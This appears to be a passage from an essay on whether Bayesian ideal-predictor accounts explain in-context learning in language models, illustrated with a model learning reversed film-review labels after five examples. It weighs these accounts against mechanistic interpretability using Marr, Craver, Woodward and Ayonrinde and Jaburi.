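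Even a perfect curve would predict only averages, not whether five examples are enough to make a model label film reviews backwards. That depends on the prior probability of that particular task. Arora and colleagues' formula can estimate this probability from a model's answers to prompts with different numbers of examples, but this requires running the model on the same task whose outcome we want to predict.

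## Can a theory of the ideal predictor explain a real model?

Suppose a language model learns to label film reviews backwards after five examples. Each example in the prompt labels a favorable review "negative" or an unfavorable one "positive". With up to four examples, the model still gives the ordinary label for a new review a higher probability than the reversed one, which counts as an error. With five, it gives the reversed label the higher probability, and its error falls. Why does this change happen?

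In a Bayesian explanation, with invented numbers, the model behaves like a predictor that allows for two tasks, ordinary and reversed labelling, with prior odds of 300 to 1 in favour of ordinary labelling. Under either task, a label follows the task's rule 80% of the time, so each reversed example favours reversed labelling by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. After four reversed examples, the odds are 256 to 300, which still favours ordinary labelling. After five, they are 1,024 to 300 in favour of reversed labelling. The fifth example therefore raises the probability of a reversed label on the next review from 0.48 to 0.66.

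The calculation doesn't involve layers, attention heads or weights. An engineer might answer the same question by pointing to heads that turn the five examples into a vector for the reversed task, and showing that the error stays high when those heads are turned off. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the Bayesian answer explains anything. They developed most of their arguments for brains, and not all of them apply to networks.

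### Explaining a behaviour by its function

David Marr held that researchers can study an information-processing system at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* applies these levels to language models. The right-hand column gives possible answers about the film reviews.

| Level | What researchers ask | Why the error fell |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what is the ideal solution? | Five examples outweigh a prior of 300 to 1 |
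| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps approximate that solution? | The network combines the examples into a vector that identifies the task |
| Implementation | How do the physical parts carry out those steps? | Certain heads, with certain weights, write the vector |

The psychologist John Anderson turned the computational level into a method called rational analysis. As Bowers and Davis describe it in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, researchers first work out the task and what information the environment offers, then use probability theory to find the best possible solution. They expect this solution to constrain theories of the mind.

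Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, call the result a teleological explanation, one that explains a behaviour by its function. They compare it to aerodynamics, which explains a good deal about how birds fly without mentioning muscle or bone. A physicist's model of flight and a biologist's model of the wing can both be right, so it makes little sense to reject one because the other fits better. They expect a correct account of the mechanism to fit better than a correct account of the function, because only the account of the mechanism can capture the departures from the ideal that the mechanism causes.

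They also imagine a future in which scientists have identified every process behind human behaviour. Many Bayesians would still want to know why people have these mechanisms and not others, and whether one principle unifies them. The induction head with a start token is an example from neural networks. Someone who traced the circuit for a three-symbol chain would find that the start token gets three times the attention weight of a match, but would need the uniform prior to explain why the ratio is three.

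Explanations by function have a firmer basis for language models than for people, because engineers wrote down the objective that pretraining optimises. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* also argues that the ideal solution is informative even when a system only roughly approximates it, because the departures show what researchers need to explain at the other levels of analysis. GPT-4's counting errors are one such departure. Order effects are another, and they led Chlon and colleagues to examine the position information inside the network.

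But a training objective explains a behaviour only if the behaviour affected the training loss. Lowering the loss is a good explanation for why a model uses the opening of a biography to predict the rest, but a weaker one for why the same model follows reversed labels. Prompts full of film reviews with reversed labels are probably very rare in ordinary text, and the LSTMs and transformers trained on GINC showed that a network can handle unusual prompts badly while its loss on documents barely changes. Following reversed labels may be a side effect of something else that did lower the loss.

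### Models that explain by leaving things out

Explanations often rely on models that are false in detail. For example, a crude model of particles hopping around a grid can reproduce the flow of a real fluid. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that such a minimal model explains the flow if physicists can also show why the molecular details don't affect it. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that a mathematical model of neurons explains in this way, and that an account which recognises only mechanistic explanations can't accommodate this. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, also defends computational explanation in neuroscience as a distinct kind of explanation.

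Other philosophers focus on how a false model can help the person using it. Catherine Elgin says such a model can give understanding by highlighting a feature it shares with the real system. Angela Potochnik argues that idealisations help people see one causal pattern among many. The film-review calculation falsely assumes that every review carries the same amount of evidence, but this simplification makes it easy to see how a few examples can overcome a strong prior, since their effects multiply.

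To use the Bayes predictor as a minimal model, researchers would have to show that the details of the network don't matter. Some evidence suggests they don't. Different circuits can give nearly the same forecast for a Markov chain, and Grau-Moya and colleagues' largest transformers and LSTMs both matched the optimal predictor on short sequences.

On longer sequences, however, only the LSTMs still predicted well. The ideal predictor is the same for both kinds of network, so it can't explain the difference. The minimal-model argument therefore works only for a limited range of networks and conditions, and so far researchers have had to find that range by experiment.

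### The demand for working parts

Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* that a model can predict a phenomenon very well without explaining it. A barometer predicts sunny weather and a rooster predicts the sunrise, but neither explains what it predicts. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles gives the positions of the planets without explaining why the planets move. Similarly, the gears of an unbeatable tic-tac-toe machine built from Tinkertoys would not explain how people play the game.

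Craver's main case is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse in a squid. They derived it partly from laws of physics and chemistry, and it accounts for many electrical features of many kinds of neurons. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that it was not an explanation. Craver argues that it became an explanation only as later researchers discovered the details of the mechanism.

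Craver places models on a scale from sketches, which have gaps, to complete descriptions of a mechanism. He warns that filler terms such as "encode" and "process" can hide a gap because they seem to name an activity. "The model inferred the task from the examples" may have this fault, because "inferred" could stand for almost any computation. He also distinguishes models of how a system might work from models of how it does work. For instance, a person can multiply using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't.

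Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a mathematical model of the brain explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. According to Ross, they also hold that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant details. Mattersberger (2024) applies a similar standard to Bayesian models of the mind in *On the Explanatory Value of Bayesian Cognitive Modelling* and concludes that they explain only to the extent that they help us understand mechanisms.

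By this standard, the same Bayesian formula can explain one network but only describe another. In the networks that had memorised their training chains, Gibson and colleagues found a vector that seemed to encode the posterior, and replacing it changed the networks' forecasts. The formula's posterior therefore corresponds to something in those networks. In an induction head with a start token, the strength of the prior corresponds to the attention on that token, but nothing corresponds to a posterior over chains.

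In the film review example, a function vector might represent the posterior, but nobody has shown that function vectors in language models represent uncertainty, so Craver would probably call the Bayesian answer a sketch of a mechanism.

Millière and Buckner (2024) make a related complaint in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They call it the redescription fallacy to try to settle what a language model can do by pointing out that it only predicts the next token. Next-token prediction can't explain why the error fell after five examples, because models that never learn to reverse the labels also predict the next token. The claim that a model is Bayesian under some unspecified prior doesn't explain it either. Specifying prior odds of 300 to 1 does exclude some outcomes, but only if there is a reason for choosing 300.

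### The charge that Bayesian models can fit anything

Some prior would fit the model's switch no matter how many examples it took. Prior odds of 30 to 1 would have fitted a switch after three examples, and odds of 30,000 to 1 would have fitted a switch after eight.

Critics of Bayesian cognitive science, which models the mind as an approximately ideal reasoner, have long made this objection. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love attacked what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism for being empirically unconstrained. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), a commentary on their article, sketches a proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality unless something limits the choice of priors, likelihoods and utilities. (The utilities measure how much the person values each outcome.)

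Bowers and Davis give examples of researchers using this freedom. One Bayesian model explained why objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast by assuming a prior in favour of slow movement, which counts for more when the visual evidence is poor. Its creators admitted they had no direct evidence for that prior. Other researchers then found that people often overestimate high speeds at low contrast. Defenders of the Bayesian approach replied that a different prior, one that rises at high speeds, could fit such results too.

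Penalty kicks in soccer are another example. Goalkeepers save the most shots when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Some researchers argued that jumping early is still optimal, because a goalkeeper who lets in a goal feels worse after standing still than after jumping. If the goalkeepers had waited, the researchers could have called that optimal too, because it maximises saves. Bowers and Davis add that Bayesian theorists rarely compare their models with simpler alternatives and neglect constraints from biology and evolution.

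In reply, Griffiths and colleagues distinguish a model from a framework. A model of a particular phenomenon makes specific assumptions, and experiments can refute it. A framework is a set of tools for building models. Experiments cannot directly refute a framework, and researchers judge it by whether its models lead to new discoveries. Griffiths and colleagues say the same is true of the germ theory of disease.

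They also argue that other kinds of models have as many adjustable parts, but that these are harder to see. For example, builders of neural network models of reading often use the logarithm of a word's frequency only because it fits the data. Some Bayesian studies do fix the prior independently. To test how people predict everyday quantities, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum collected real data on how those quantities are distributed and derived the model's predictions from it.

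According to Griffiths and colleagues, most Bayesians do not claim that the mind is optimal. Exact inference over the roughly 1,000 types of smell receptor would be intractable, so a close match with the ideal should lead researchers to look for a workable approximation. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues deny that Bayesian Fundamentalism exists and say that researchers in the field care a great deal about algorithms and neural circuits.

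The distinction between models and frameworks is reasonable, but it limits what the Bayesian claim can explain. If "in-context learning is Bayesian" names a framework, it can't itself explain why the error fell, because only a model with a definite prior could do that.

The criticism about goals mostly doesn't apply to networks. Researchers can't rescue a failed prediction about a pretrained network by inventing a new goal for it, as they did for the goalkeepers, because everyone knows the goal was low log loss. The criticism applies more to chatbots, whose later training also rewards other things. Whether the criticism about priors applies depends on the experiment. Feder and Urbanke chose the prior themselves and had nothing left to adjust when they made their four advance predictions. For a model trained on internet text, nobody knows the prior, so the criticism applies in full.

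The complaint that such theories are not tested against rivals is partly out of date, because Arora and colleagues tested their formula against three others. On real language models, though, the rivals fitted about as well, as Bowers and Davis would have expected. Their point about biology also has a counterpart here, since architecture and training method limit what a network can learn, and the theory of the ideal predictor leaves both out.

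### What would have changed the result

According to the philosopher James Woodward, causes are things that one could change to make a difference. Millière and Buckner say that X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while all other variables stay fixed. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the needle's position isn't a direct cause of the weather. Craver uses the same idea to explain why mechanisms matter. With a deeper explanation, people can predict what would happen under a wider range of changes, which gives them more control.

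The Bayesian account of the film reviews answers several questions of this kind without any mechanism:

| Change | Answer from the Bayesian account |
|---|---|
| Clearer reviews, so that each example counts 9 to 1 | The error falls after three examples |
| More reversed labels in the training text, so that the prior odds are 10 to 1 | The error falls after two examples |
| The same five examples in another order | No change |
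| Some attention heads switched off | No answer |

The answer about order is often wrong for real transformers, and the question about attention heads needs an account of the mechanism. But researchers have run experiments like the one in the second row. Panwar and colleagues reversed a preference for low frequencies by changing what the networks trained on, and Deora and colleagues eliminated a preference for simple Markov chains in the same way. These experiments are interventions in Woodward's sense, and they show that the mixture of training tasks affects how a network uses its context.

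The Bayes predictor and the network agree because both depend on the same distribution of tasks. Strictly speaking, the predictor does not cause the network's behaviour, since changing a program that calculates the Bayes forecast would not change the network. The task distribution explains the behaviour, and Bayes' rule describes how the behaviour should depend on it.

An experiment with chimpanzees that Craver describes shows the danger of knowing only a regularity. Daniel Povinelli put a peanut in a clear tube with a small trap in the bottom. Three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert a stick at the end farther from the peanut, which let them push it out without it falling into the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over so that the trap was harmless, they kept doing this. Similarly, someone who knew only that five examples had been enough could not predict how many would be needed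 if the reviews became clearer. The Bayesian account can predict the effect of that change, but not the effect of altering the network itself.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it represents limits understanding more than ignorance of the model's inner workings does. Her argument is about scientists who use neural networks to study the world, but it can also be applied to scientists who use the Bayes predictor to study networks. On this view, the film-review explanation is weak because it lacks evidence that the figure of 300 to 1 reflects anything about the training text. With the urns or Markov chains, the experimenter can supply that evidence, even if nobody has traced the circuit.

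### Criteria for good explanations

Mechanistic explanations can fail too. Two research teams studied the same kind of network on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses this case to argue that researchers need agreed criteria for choosing between explanations.

In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is about the network itself and not the software around it, refers to real entities inside the network, traces an unbroken causal chain, and makes testable predictions. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

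The Bayesian answer about the film reviews can be behaviourally faithful, and it makes testable predictions once someone fixes the prior. But it traces no causal chain through the network, so it is not a mechanistic explanation by these conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would class it with explanations that appeal to a purpose or a general law, though they don't regard work outside their definition as useless.

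For choosing between valid explanations, they list qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was built on, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new data. They rank fruitfulness among the most important qualities, along with simplicity and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if small edits to it only lower the score

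log P(data | E) − complexity of E.

The film-review explanation does badly here if the only evidence is the switch after five examples, because any prior odds between 256 and 1,024 to 1 would fit. Experiments with other sets of reviews could narrow that range. With no examples in the prompt, the model's confidence in the ordinary label shows how much evidence one example should carry. If that confidence is 90% on a set of clearer reviews, each example counts 9 to 1, and a switch after three would require prior odds between 81 and 729 to 1. If it is 67% on a vaguer set, each example counts 2 to 1, and a switch after nine would require prior odds between 256 and 512 to 1. Together, the three results would narrow the range to between 256 and 512 to 1, and the account would have failed if the ranges had not overlapped.

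A related quality, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation ties observations together:

co-explanation = log₂ [ P(all the observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ].

Suppose there are four equally likely switching points for clear reviews and four for vague ones. An account that treats the two sets separately gives each pair of switching points a probability of 1/16. An account with a single prior, in which one switching point determines the other, gives the pair that occurs a probability of 1/4. This is four times as high, so the co-explanation is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

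Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current circuit explanations do poorly at unifying different observations and appealing to general laws, because researchers tend to study one circuit for one task. The Bayesian account is strongest on these two criteria, since it applies the same rule to coins, Markov chains and film reviews. Its simplicity is debatable because the short rule requires a long prior for real text.

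### Prediction, explanation and understanding

We can predict a model's results without explaining them. A logistic curve fitted to the model's results with one to four examples might correctly predict the result with five. But it couldn't predict how the results would change with clearer reviews, because nothing in the curve represents how clear the reviews are.

A theory can also explain a result that nobody could have predicted. No one knew the prior odds before the test, so no one could have known that five examples would be enough. The Bayesian account can still explain afterwards why the examples had an effect and what would have made them work sooner, provided that other experiments support it.

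Unlike either of these, understanding depends on what a person can grasp. A complete record of the network's calculations on the five-example prompt would contain the whole causal chain, but nobody could take it in. Craver himself says that a complete description of a mechanism would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings", who can't keep track of so many details at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing that a critical system is safe takes more precision than steering a model roughly.

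Some gaps in a rough theory matter much more than others when forecasting how a model will behave in new conditions. Not knowing the circuit is harmless as long as the network stays close to the ideal predictor. But two networks can behave alike in every familiar condition and differently in new ones, as the transformers and LSTMs did on longer sequences, and tests on familiar data can't reveal this difference.

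An uncertain prior matters mainly for short prompts, unless it rules out the new task altogether. Small errors in each prediction matter mainly when the model's output becomes part of its input. Limits on computation are harder to allow for, because the theory can't predict which tasks will be too hard for a given network.

The most worrying departures occur where training never penalised them, as when Feder and Urbanke tested a coin network on a bias absent from its training data. Reversed film reviews may be a similar case for a language model. Researchers could test this by training networks with different architectures on the same text, several times each, and recording how many examples each network needs before it switches. If one architecture consistently needed five examples and another nine, the training text alone could not explain how many were needed, and researchers would have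 to look for the reason inside the networks.
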